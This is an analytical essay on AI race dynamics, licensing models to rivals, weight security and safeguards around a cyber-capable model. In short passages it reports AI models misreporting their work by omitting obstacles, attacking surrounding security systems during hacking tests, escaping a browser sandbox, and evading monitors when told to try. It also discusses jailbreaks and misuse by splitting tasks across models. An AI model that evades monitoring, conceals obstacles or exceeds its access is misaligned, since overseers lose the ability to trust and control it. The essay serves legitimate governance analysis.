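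A lab that is a year ahead of its nearest rival could spend part of that year testing its next model without being overtaken. If it licenses its methods to the rival, it loses that time, and a company that was dropping out of the race may rejoin it. But the rival no longer has to skip safety tests to catch up, and if both companies will profit from the next model whoever builds it, neither has as much reason to hurry.

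*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes safety as a collective action problem. Many companies would prefer everyone to be careful, but a company that is careful alone may lose its place in the market. Cooperation is easier when a company loses little by being careful while others are not, and gains little by exploiting others' caution. Sharing could help with both, since a company with access to its rival's model loses less if it falls behind. But the paper also notes that AI may be a race with no finish line, where the leader has less reason to trade safety for speed when its lead is large. Sharing shrinks that lead, so it could give the leader more reason to make that trade.

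### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) offers a simple model of this trade. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then has a probability of 1 − *s* of causing a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

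If there is no disaster, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*. Here *e* is *enmity*, which measures how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. At an enmity of 0.4, a team considers a rival's victory 40 percent as bad as a disaster, so a loser gets 0.6.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 above the second team's, enmity is 0.8, and the teams know each other's capabilities. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can expect a payoff of 0.1 if it loses, which is (1 − 0.8) × 0.5, but almost 0.3 if it cuts its own safety to just under 0.3 and wins. The leader has to lower its safety to 0.25 before the second team stops gaining by undercutting it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that, in general, the winner's safety is the lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

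The formula shows why sharing could go either way:

| What the two teams share | Lead | Enmity | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Profits only | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Capability only | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 75% |

The winner can take more safety precautions when enmity is lower or its lead is larger. Sharing profits lowers enmity, but sharing capability shrinks the lead, so a licence that does both makes the winner safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. This is an inference from the formula, since Armstrong and colleagues did not study licences.

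A licence to a team far behind the top two would change nothing in this model unless it lifted that team into second place. On average, though, having more teams narrows the gap between the top two, which raises the chance of disaster. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 0.4 and enmity is 0.8, the average chance of disaster is about 83 percent with two teams, 87.5 percent with three and 92 percent with five.

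*Racing to the precipice* also finds that the danger grows when teams know more about each other. A rival with hosted access learns roughly how good the leader's released model is, so even this limited sharing could do some harm. But the teams in the paper's analysis choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to each other afterwards. Information looks more useful in analyses where a company can see its rival slow down and do the same.

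### Do people who fall behind take more risks?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play such a race online as competing technology companies. They analysed 338 participants. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more right away. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

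Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The result about falling behind comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions.

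In that analysis, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent if both players had just chosen Safe (a coefficient of −0.296, *p* = 0.048), so a player one step behind had odds about a third higher than a player who was level. But the effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being ahead was instead associated with slightly more Unsafe choices.

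The opponent's behaviour was a stronger predictor. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Winners chose Unsafe more often on average than losers, as expected, since Unsafe was faster.

The experiment is weak evidence that helping a laggard catch up would make it more careful. It did not test licensing, because every pair played under the same competitive rules and players could not share progress or agree to split the prize. The setback also hurt only the player who had it, whereas a catastrophe caused by one AI lab could hurt everyone.

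### When a leader might wait for its rival

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any time. A company's speed ranges from 0, a pause, to 1, which is racing. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, somewhere between the two. If a company has capability *A* and its rival has *B*, its profit at that moment is

exp(α*A* − β*B*), where α is greater than β and both are positive.

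So a company gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but both gain if they advance together.

The danger depends on *D*, the distance between the more capable company and the current state of safety. If capability is level with safety or behind it, there is no risk. If it is ahead, disaster arrives at the rate

λ(*D*) = λ₀ + φ(*D*),

where λ₀ is a possible jump in risk at the boundary and φ(*D*) rises, or at least does not fall, as the distance grows. Disaster ends both companies' profits for good. To work out what a plan is worth today, Fudenberg and Koh multiply the profit at each moment *t* by exp(−*rt* − Λ) and add up the results. Here *r* is the discount rate and Λ is the risk accumulated so far, so the factor shrinks profits that are distant or that the company may not survive to collect.

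They then compare two patterns of behaviour. In *racing*, both companies always develop at full speed. In *pacing*, a company that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may keep developing for a while, then pause until its rival or safety research catches up. Once the companies are tied, they pause together if they are not too far ahead of safety research, and afterwards advance only as fast as it does.

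Which pattern can last depends on the *effective hazard*. This is the constant rate of disaster at which racing from the safety boundary would be worth as much as it is under the actual, changing risk. The middle column of the table uses α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing; two companies level with safety cannot pace together forever |
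| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not permanent racing by both |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that both companies get by racing instead of pacing. If the risk is smaller than this, they would rather race. The upper limit is what one company gains by racing when its rival is racing too. Between the limits, both would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. In one example where the rival never slows down, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it keeps racing.

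Sharing could help by shortening the time the lagging company spends developing at full speed. Under pacing, it does so until it catches up with the leader, and a licence would let it catch up sooner. Its catching up adds no danger in this model, because danger depends only on the leader's capability. But the leader earns more while it is ahead, so it would want payment for giving up that advantage.

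Sharing profits can also make pacing harder to sustain. Suppose a licence halves β, so that a rival's progress hurts less, and changes nothing else. The lower limit in the example then rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the disaster rate is a constant 0.6 whenever capability is ahead of safety, pacing is possible before the licence but cannot last after it. The companies now gain more by advancing together, so it takes a greater danger to make them stop. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, less rivalry always makes the winner at least as safe. The results differ because the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep earning more as they advance, while Armstrong's teams compete for a single prize of fixed size.

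### Three labs, and 18 months or 69

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a quantitative model of a race between several labs. The race covers a "takeoff period", from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Finishing earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but going faster increases the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's profits.

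| Arrangement | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a head start half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| A common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Instant publication of all findings | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

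The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three racing labs would move at that speed, and the model then implies 69 months under a common rule. None of these numbers is a forecast. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent.

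The labs race because each one demands a much larger safety gain before accepting a month's delay than a common rule would. Under a common rule, the month has to reduce the accumulated hazard by 0.25 percentage points to make up for receiving the profits later. A racing lab requires about 8.3 points. The increase includes 0.5 points because the lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, and 7.5 points because it might lose the prize.

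Instant publication removes both extra amounts. All the labs work from the same findings, so nobody can get ahead, and each lab's research moves every lab equally towards the danger. Each lab therefore requires only 0.25 points, as under the common rule. Gan lists three ways real publication falls short of this: a delay gives the publisher a head start, labs can keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what the labs publish.

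This result is also limited as evidence that sharing slows research, because Gan's model leaves out the most obvious way that sharing speeds it up. Labs that share findings can avoid repeating each other's work, but Gan measures their combined effort by its average, so three labs that pool their findings advance no faster than one of them would alone. Gan's own formula for arrival dates implies that three labs would finish in about 12.5 months instead of 18 if they combined their research computing without any duplication and kept half of it on research. They might still choose to slow down.

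The model also leaves out income from customers, which is most of what a licence to a rival would change. It fixes each lab's spending on safety and assumes that each lab chooses one research share and keeps it throughout. Gan acknowledges that service revenue, visible leads and changing strategies could alter the result.

### What a licence between two labs might change

Neither Fudenberg and Koh nor Gan models a licence between two companies, so applying their results to one is partly guesswork. The most important difference is that companies outside the licence are racing too. If OpenAI and SpaceX shared everything, they would have less reason to race each other, but both would still have to worry about Anthropic and Google.

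| What the rival gets | The leader's lead | The reward for arriving first | Likely effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to resell | Almost unchanged, if the rival does not distill the model | Slightly smaller, because the rival can sell the leader's model too | Small |
| Hosted access for its own engineers | Shrinks a little as the rival works faster | Unchanged | Faster |
| Weights | Shrinks at once, until the leader's next model | Smaller for this generation only | Faster for the rival |
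| Training methods, once | Shrinks most | Unchanged for later models | Faster, and possibly one more serious racer |
| All new findings, shared both ways | Disappears between the partners | Much smaller between the partners | Could be slower, if no outsider is close behind |

OpenAI's agreement lets SpaceX resell hosted access to OpenAI's models, which probably does little to slow the race or speed it up. The revenue might help OpenAI pay for more research, and SpaceX may feel less pressure to improve Grok, but both effects are speculative.

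The number of labs matters in Gan's model because each one competes for the prize. If a licence added a third lab to a two-lab race, takeoff would shorten from about 28 months to 18. A licence that only let an existing lab sell a better coding tool would not have this effect.

### Sharing in exchange for restraint

A lab could also share its capabilities in exchange for a slowdown. The best-known example is in OpenAI's charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that was close to AGI and to assist it instead. The promise would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

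Here the laggard helps the leader, so the leader keeps its lead and one lab drops out of the race. In Gan's scenario, going from three racing labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. But that estimate doesn't include the effect of OpenAI's assistance, which could make the leader faster unless both sides agreed to use it for safety.

A competitor would be unwise to rely on the promise. OpenAI would have to decide that the competitor shared its values, just as AGI became most valuable. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from a group that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, lists the promise as surviving along with the rest of the charter. But Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that Sam Altman published new principles for the company in April 2026. According to index.vn's *openai updates guiding principles with three key changes since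 the 2018 version*, they do not mention stepping aside for a rival, though leaving the promise out is not the same as withdrawing it.

Willison noted that the revision of Microsoft's licence that same month also appeared to end a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights if OpenAI achieved AGI. Companies can easily agree on terms for a distant event and then renegotiate them as it approaches.

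A promise by the leader to share after it wins has a similar weakness. If sole control of the first AGI would be worth 1,000 to the winner and sharing it would be worth 600, the others should believe the promise only if the penalty for breaking it would be more than 400. A court could impose such a penalty on an ordinary company, but Bova and colleagues point out that a company with transformative AI might be able to disrupt the legal proceedings.

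They analyse a *windfall clause*, a proposal from 2020 under which AI developers commit in advance to give away much of any extremely large profits. If the winner donates a share τ to good causes, its rivals mind losing less. Enmity falls by the factor

(1 − τ) / (1 − τ*w*),

where *w* measures how bad the companies consider the donation compared with a disaster. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, donating half the prize to causes with a *w* of 0.2 raises the winner's safety from 0.25 to 0.45.

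Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous, and that they rarely want to leave once they learn who is ahead. The clause would take effect only if every competitor signed, so no company would have to give away profits while a rival kept its own. This makes it more plausible that companies would join, but not that the winner would pay.

Companies can also share profits earlier, by owning part of each other. Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI, gains if OpenAI wins, and its stake does not by itself reduce OpenAI's technical lead. In Armstrong's model, this is the better combination because it lowers enmity without narrowing the lead. But such stakes could weaken ordinary competition between the companies.

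### Access that depends on pacing

A leading lab could offer a rival access to its models for as long as the rival kept to an agreed pace of development. No lab is publicly known to have made such a deal, and one would raise the same antitrust problems as any other agreement to slow down.

Hosted access suits this purpose because the leader can withdraw it. Suppose access is worth 10 a month to the rival for two years, and the rival could gain 25 a month by secretly racing until the leader found out and cut off access. If detection takes three months, the rival gains 75 but loses 21 months of access, worth 210, so it does better by keeping the deal. If detection takes eight months, it gains 200 and loses only 160, so it does better by cheating. With these numbers, the deal deters cheating only if the leader can detect it within about seven months.

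Fudenberg and Koh similarly conclude that when companies see each other's models only after release, a company that cheats can race ahead unnoticed and keep its lead. If safety research moves at half the full speed of development and new models stay hidden for six months, the cheating company gains three months of full-speed development. At moderate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each lab could shorten the delay.

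Hosted access is a poor substitute for such an evaluator, because it lets the leader see how the rival uses the leader's model but not what the rival is training. If the leader offered access in exchange for a promise to slow down, it would also be giving the rival a tool that helps it go faster. xAI's engineers, for example, were using Claude to write code before Anthropic cut them off. The leader could let only the rival's customers use the model, if it could trust the rival to respect that limit.

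Trust matters even if companies can detect fairly quickly whether a rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which stopping is permanent and each company suspects that its rival might be a type that never stops. If they trust each other very little, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop immediately or race until disaster. Somewhat faster detection can then make matters worse, because each company prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop, but very fast detection solves this problem.

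Fudenberg and Koh report that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, answered "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September covers safety controls and audits but not speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race, although the audits could still reduce risk.

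### The lead as time for safety work

A lab that cannot get such an agreement may prefer to keep its lead and use it to pause alone. How much time a lead provides depends on how the follower makes progress. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries, with the follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, which means picking up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month.

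If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it has less left to learn from the leader as it catches up. At the start, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. In the same scenario, a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later level of capability by about 64 percent, and a leader that spent its whole lead on that research would still not have fallen behind.

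A licence for training methods would immediately give the follower much of what it would otherwise learn gradually. How much time the leader lost would also depend on the follower's computing power. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. SpaceX has enough computing power to rent some to Anthropic, so a lab that gave SpaceX its methods might not stay ahead for long. All these figures come from an invented scenario about countries, and companies may learn from each other faster than countries do because employees move between them.

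The argument also assumes that the leader would use its lead to work on safety. The leader might instead build more products or keep racing to extend its lead. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader far enough ahead of safety research never stops racing.

Anthropic had pledged to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. After it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable because a lab that pauses while equally advanced rivals continue may lose customers and influence without making the world much safer.

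However, a pause can reduce the risk of catastrophe even without a lead. In Gan's race between three equal labs, if one cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This is only 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve, but it is still large for one company to make. The company would have a much smaller chance of winning the prize, which is presumably why Anthropic does not promise to pause without a lead.

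The policy also fits badly with sharing in exchange for restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two tied companies can pause together as long as each can see what the other is doing, but under Anthropic's policy a tie is a reason to keep going. A lab with such a policy can sell hosted access, as Anthropic does to SpaceX and Google, without losing much of its lead. But it has a safety argument for refusing to share its training methods, which it could also use if it only wanted to win.

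## Is dangerous capability safer with one lab or with several?

A dangerous model is harder to steal if few companies hold its weights. But if several companies can use it, it may do more good and give its owner less power over everyone else. Hosted access eases this conflict because a lab can let many organisations use the model without giving them the weights.

### More copies mean more targets

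Suppose each site that stores a model's weights has a 5 percent chance of having them stolen in a year, independently of the other sites. With *n* sites, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5 percent for one site, 9.75 percent for two and 22.6 percent for five. Most of the damage comes from the first theft, because the thief can copy the file and pass it on.

In practice the risks of theft at different sites are correlated. If five sites run the same software and a flaw in it is the only way in, thieves can enter all of them or none, so a theft is no more likely with five sites than with one. But a licence can also increase the risk if the companies' engineers share passwords to install updates, because someone who breaks into one company may then reach the other.

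Sites also differ in quality, and thieves can choose where to attack. The weakest site therefore matters most:

| Licensor's yearly risk | Rival's yearly risk | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No copy | 5% |
| 5% | 5% | 9.75% |
| 5% | 20% | 24% |
| 1% | 20% | 20.8% |

If the rival's risk is 20 percent, the licensor would lower the overall risk only slightly by cutting its own from 5 percent to 1 percent. It would lower the overall risk much more by bringing the rival up to its own safety standard before sending it anything.

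*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels that a contract could use. A system at a given level can probably stop the attackers listed beside that level.

| Level | Attackers | Their budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A skilled professional looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
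| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

RAND judged that no lab could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would require help from the national security community. It also recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing how many people can access the weights, both of which are harder when the weights are licensed to another lab.

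A lab that licenses its weights to nobody may still keep them in many places. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, all serve Claude from their own clouds. Licensing one of these hosts to read the weights would mainly add people who could leak them. Licensing a company that doesn't host the model would add those people and another place where the weights are kept.

The rival would also need to match the licensor's internal controls. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the highest risk level in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company strengthened the encryption of its weights, isolated its testing environments and restricted the model's access to networks and tools. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements.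 OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for such a model, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. But the framework binds only OpenAI, so a weights licence would have to impose the same duties on the rival.

The model itself could also cause a leak. The GPT-6.2 system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, warns that AI agents doing research may have opportunities to obtain passwords or model weights. Every company that runs such agents inside its own systems adds another place this could happen.

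### What a licensor has to control

On 1 September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

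Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led tests, it escaped from a browser's *sandbox*, the barrier that separates a web page from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine.

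OpenAI ran the V8 test with the looser restrictions it gives approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue, so ordinary customers should not see the same behaviour. How much those customers can do depends on the safeguards, some of which have to work inside the rival's product.

When a customer types a request in Grok Build, SpaceX's program adds instructions and files to it and sends it to OpenAI's servers, which run the model. SpaceX's program then carries out whatever commands the model generates, often on the customer's computer. The table shows what OpenAI would need from SpaceX at each step.

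| Safeguard | Where it works | What OpenAI needs from the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the model | Very little |
| Filters that look for harmful requests | OpenAI's servers | The full conversation, and a way to link related ones |
| Stricter limits for high-risk users | OpenAI's servers | A stable identifier for each user |
| Monitoring for unauthorised actions | OpenAI's servers | Software that stops when OpenAI stops the task |
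| Approval of risky commands | The rival's product | A design as careful as OpenAI's own |
| Closing accounts | The rival's systems | Prompt action |

Trained refusals stay in place whoever sells the model. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But someone who can retry many times will sometimes succeed, so OpenAI also relies on the other layers.

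OpenAI's limits on high-risk users are more likely to fail here, because Grok Build's requests may all arrive from one large SpaceX account. OpenAI's API has a field where a customer can send a scrambled identifier for each user, which would let OpenAI tell users apart without learning their names. A licence could require SpaceX to use this field, and the condition would be fairly easy to meet, but OpenAI would have to trust SpaceX to notice when a banned user comes back under a new account.

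Another weakness is that a user can divide a task between models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people could get harmful results by giving the difficult but harmless parts to a strong model and the easy but harmful parts to a weak one with fewer safeguards. A tool that offers many models makes this more convenient, but anyone can already do it by copying text from one program to another.

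The menu also creates commercial pressure to weaken safeguards. If Astra refuses a legitimate request, the customer can switch to another lab's model in seconds and may stay there. SpaceX might then ask OpenAI for looser filters, and OpenAI would have a financial reason to agree.

### Which Astra do Grok Build's customers get?

They almost certainly get GPT-6.2 Astra, which is newer than the version OpenAI first classed as Critical. EconoTimes' *Grok Build Adds OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Models to Terminal Coding Agent* (2026) reports that customers on the Premium, Teams and Enterprise plans can use GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. EconoTimes is a minor news site, but OpenAI had released both models on 17 November, two weeks before the agreement.

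GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model for everyday work, are also rated Critical for cybersecurity, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). On an OpenAI test using recent flaws in V8 and Chrome, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code on the target in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 50.5 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 31.5 percent for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore has to protect Sol, the ordinary option on Grok Build's menu, almost as carefully as Astra.

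Neither company has published the safeguards in the agreement, but OpenAI's general rules suggest what they probably include. At launch, OpenAI allowed only a small, separately approved group called Daybreak Red to use GPT-6.2 with fewer cyber refusals, according to the system card as quoted by thezvi. A Grok Build subscription would presumably not get a customer into that group. OpenAI also tightened the default restrictions for everyone else. It acknowledged that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, Infobae reported.

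OpenAI's monitor probably also covers the tasks of Grok Build's customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra, said that the company monitored all outside use in which the model operates tools, which took significant computing power. Grok Build is a coding agent and operates tools constantly, and SpaceX seems unlikely to have negotiated an exception after the dispute over trust.

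It is less clear what happens when the monitor flags an action. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action, but through the API the task stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). However, OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says the monitoring is asynchronous and triggers alerts when necessary. An asynchronous check runs alongside the model instead of holding up each step, so it could detect a harmful command after the agent has already run it. Grok Build may get one of these arrangements or a special one. If it gets the standard API treatment, some of its customers' legitimate tasks will stop in cases where Codex users could approve the action and continue.

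The monitor may also be unreliable, since GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to try. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at this in some tests. GPT-6.2 was also easier to trick into breaking its rules in early tests, so OpenAI adjusted its refusals. But when OpenAI tested whether models given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 percent of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none.

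The new version's resistance to distillation may help explain the agreement. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* says that attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections, but only 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. This improvement might be part of the "technical progress" OpenAI mentioned in December, though OpenAI has not said so.

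### Giving defenders a head start

The case for sharing starts with the fact that the same model can help both attackers and defenders. If both get it on the same day, attackers have an advantage, because they need only one unfixed flaw while defenders have to fix all the important ones. A lab can therefore give defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. A small group of defenders fixes 10 percent of the remaining flaws each week, and a larger group fixes 20 percent. The number left for attackers depends on how long the defenders have:

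| Head start | Small group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 810 | 640 |
| 12 weeks | 282 | 69 |
| 26 weeks | 65 | 3 |

Inviting more defenders for 12 weeks does about as much good here as giving the small group 26 weeks. But each new participant is another organisation whose staff or passwords might give an attacker early access. Twenty percent a week may also be optimistic, because the model can find flaws faster than people can repair them. Users then have to install each repair, and until they do, attackers can study it to identify the flaw.

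The best safety argument for supplying a rival is probably that refusing every rival would exclude the companies best able to protect billions of people. Google maintains Chrome and Android, and Microsoft maintains Windows. But this argument only supports limited access. Google's security staff can repair Chrome with hosted access to the model, and Google doesn't need to resell the model or train on its answers.

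Governments may also decide who gets the head start. Semafor reported that on the same day in June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners and the US government cleared Mythos 5 for selected US institutions. European officials were frustrated at depending on American decisions. Their complaint has some merit, because a hospital in Paris may run the same software as one in Boston, and attackers can reach both.

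### Exclusive access and the concentration of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) focuses more on the danger from people who control a powerful model than from people who might steal it. Someone who wants to seize power today needs many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems could do enough of these people's work, a small group would no longer need their cooperation.

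One danger Davidson and colleagues describe is *exclusive access*. The leaders of a lab or a government might have AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning strategy, and perhaps nobody outside the group would even know about it. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend sharing these capabilities among several independent parties, so that each can resist the others.

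The argument for sharing is more convincing for some capabilities than others. If several organisations have a model that finds software flaws, they can repair their systems before anyone attacks. If several have a model that designs biological weapons, each could do terrible harm, and having the model too would give the others much less protection. Sharing also lets more groups try to seize power, though it makes each attempt less likely to succeed.

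OpenAI's agreement with SpaceX provides very little of this protection. If OpenAI's leaders tried to seize power using their best model, they would presumably switch off SpaceX's access first. They could also use an unreleased model that SpaceX had never seen. To be a real check on OpenAI, SpaceX would need a strong model that OpenAI could not withdraw. Grok might become one, and so might a model whose weights SpaceX had licensed.

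It also matters who the independent parties are. Giving one more technology billionaire access to a powerful model does little to help a court or a legislature. Davidson and colleagues' concern is more a reason to give public institutions, auditors and a lab's own employees enough access to notice an abuse, and to keep several separate labs in business. Competition between labs already provides some of this protection, but it also leads to the racing that other researchers worry about.

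### Do rivals find faults that the developer misses?

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. They used ordinary API access with some of the outer safeguards relaxed, and published their findings that August.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, including making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks. The reasoning model o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most tests. Anthropic also found some sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, in nearly all the models from both companies.

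OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they were good at following their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. On questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models refused up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less but made more mistakes. Some attacks, such as rewording a dangerous request in the past tense, worked better on Claude than on o3.

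These results are useful, but they don't prove that either developer had missed the faults. OpenAI had already withdrawn an overly flattering version of GPT-4o that April. The misuse findings are more impressive because GPT-4.1 was on sale at the time, but Anthropic tested it in artificial scenarios without all the protections that apply in real use.

A rival is a good tester in some ways, because it has skilled staff, its own tests, and no reason to play down a model's flaws. For the same reasons, the developer might suspect it of exaggerating those flaws, or of using the tests to learn how to improve its own model.

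The two labs do not appear to have published a second round. OpenAI has since used outside testers that do not sell competing models, and their findings sometimes differed from its own. According to thezvi, OpenAI's biology tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, but a group called Sequitur Research found large improvements. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's test of browser flaws showed a big jump, while the security firm Irregular saw no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. The tests measured different things, so both results could be right, but a customer who read only OpenAI's numbers would have got a different picture of the risk than one who also read the outside results.

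Labs can test each other's models without a commercial agreement, which weakens testing as a reason to supply rivals. The 2025 exercise needed only temporary access to a few models. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access in August 2025, it said it would still allow safety evaluations. A testing agreement can also cover a model with its filters switched off, which a customer would never get.

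Commercial use reveals some faults that a test would miss. Grok Build's customers will try Astra on strange old code that no tester would think of, and some will see it do something alarming. Whether OpenAI learns of these incidents depends on what SpaceX is required to report.

### One flaw in many products

When several companies sell the same model, customers of each are exposed to its faults. Infobae noted that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol more often fail to mention obstacles when they report on their work. A developer might therefore believe that an agent had fixed a bug when it had got stuck. Codex and Grok Build both offer these models, so a customer who switches from one to the other to avoid the problem will still encounter it.

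Suppose ten coding tools each have a 2 percent chance of a serious model flaw in a year. If they use ten independent models, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one tool has a flaw, but almost no chance that all ten do. If they share one model, the chance of any flaw falls to 2 percent, but a flaw would affect all ten tools at once. The expected number of affected tools is 0.2 either way.

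Whether ten tools failing at once is worse than ten failing separately depends on the harm. If each broken tool costs its customers $1 million, the total is the same on average. But if hospitals and banks can cope with one broken tool by switching to another, ten failures at once would be far more than ten times as bad as one. One advantage of a hosted model is that OpenAI can repair it once for every product.

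### How long can a lab withhold a capability?

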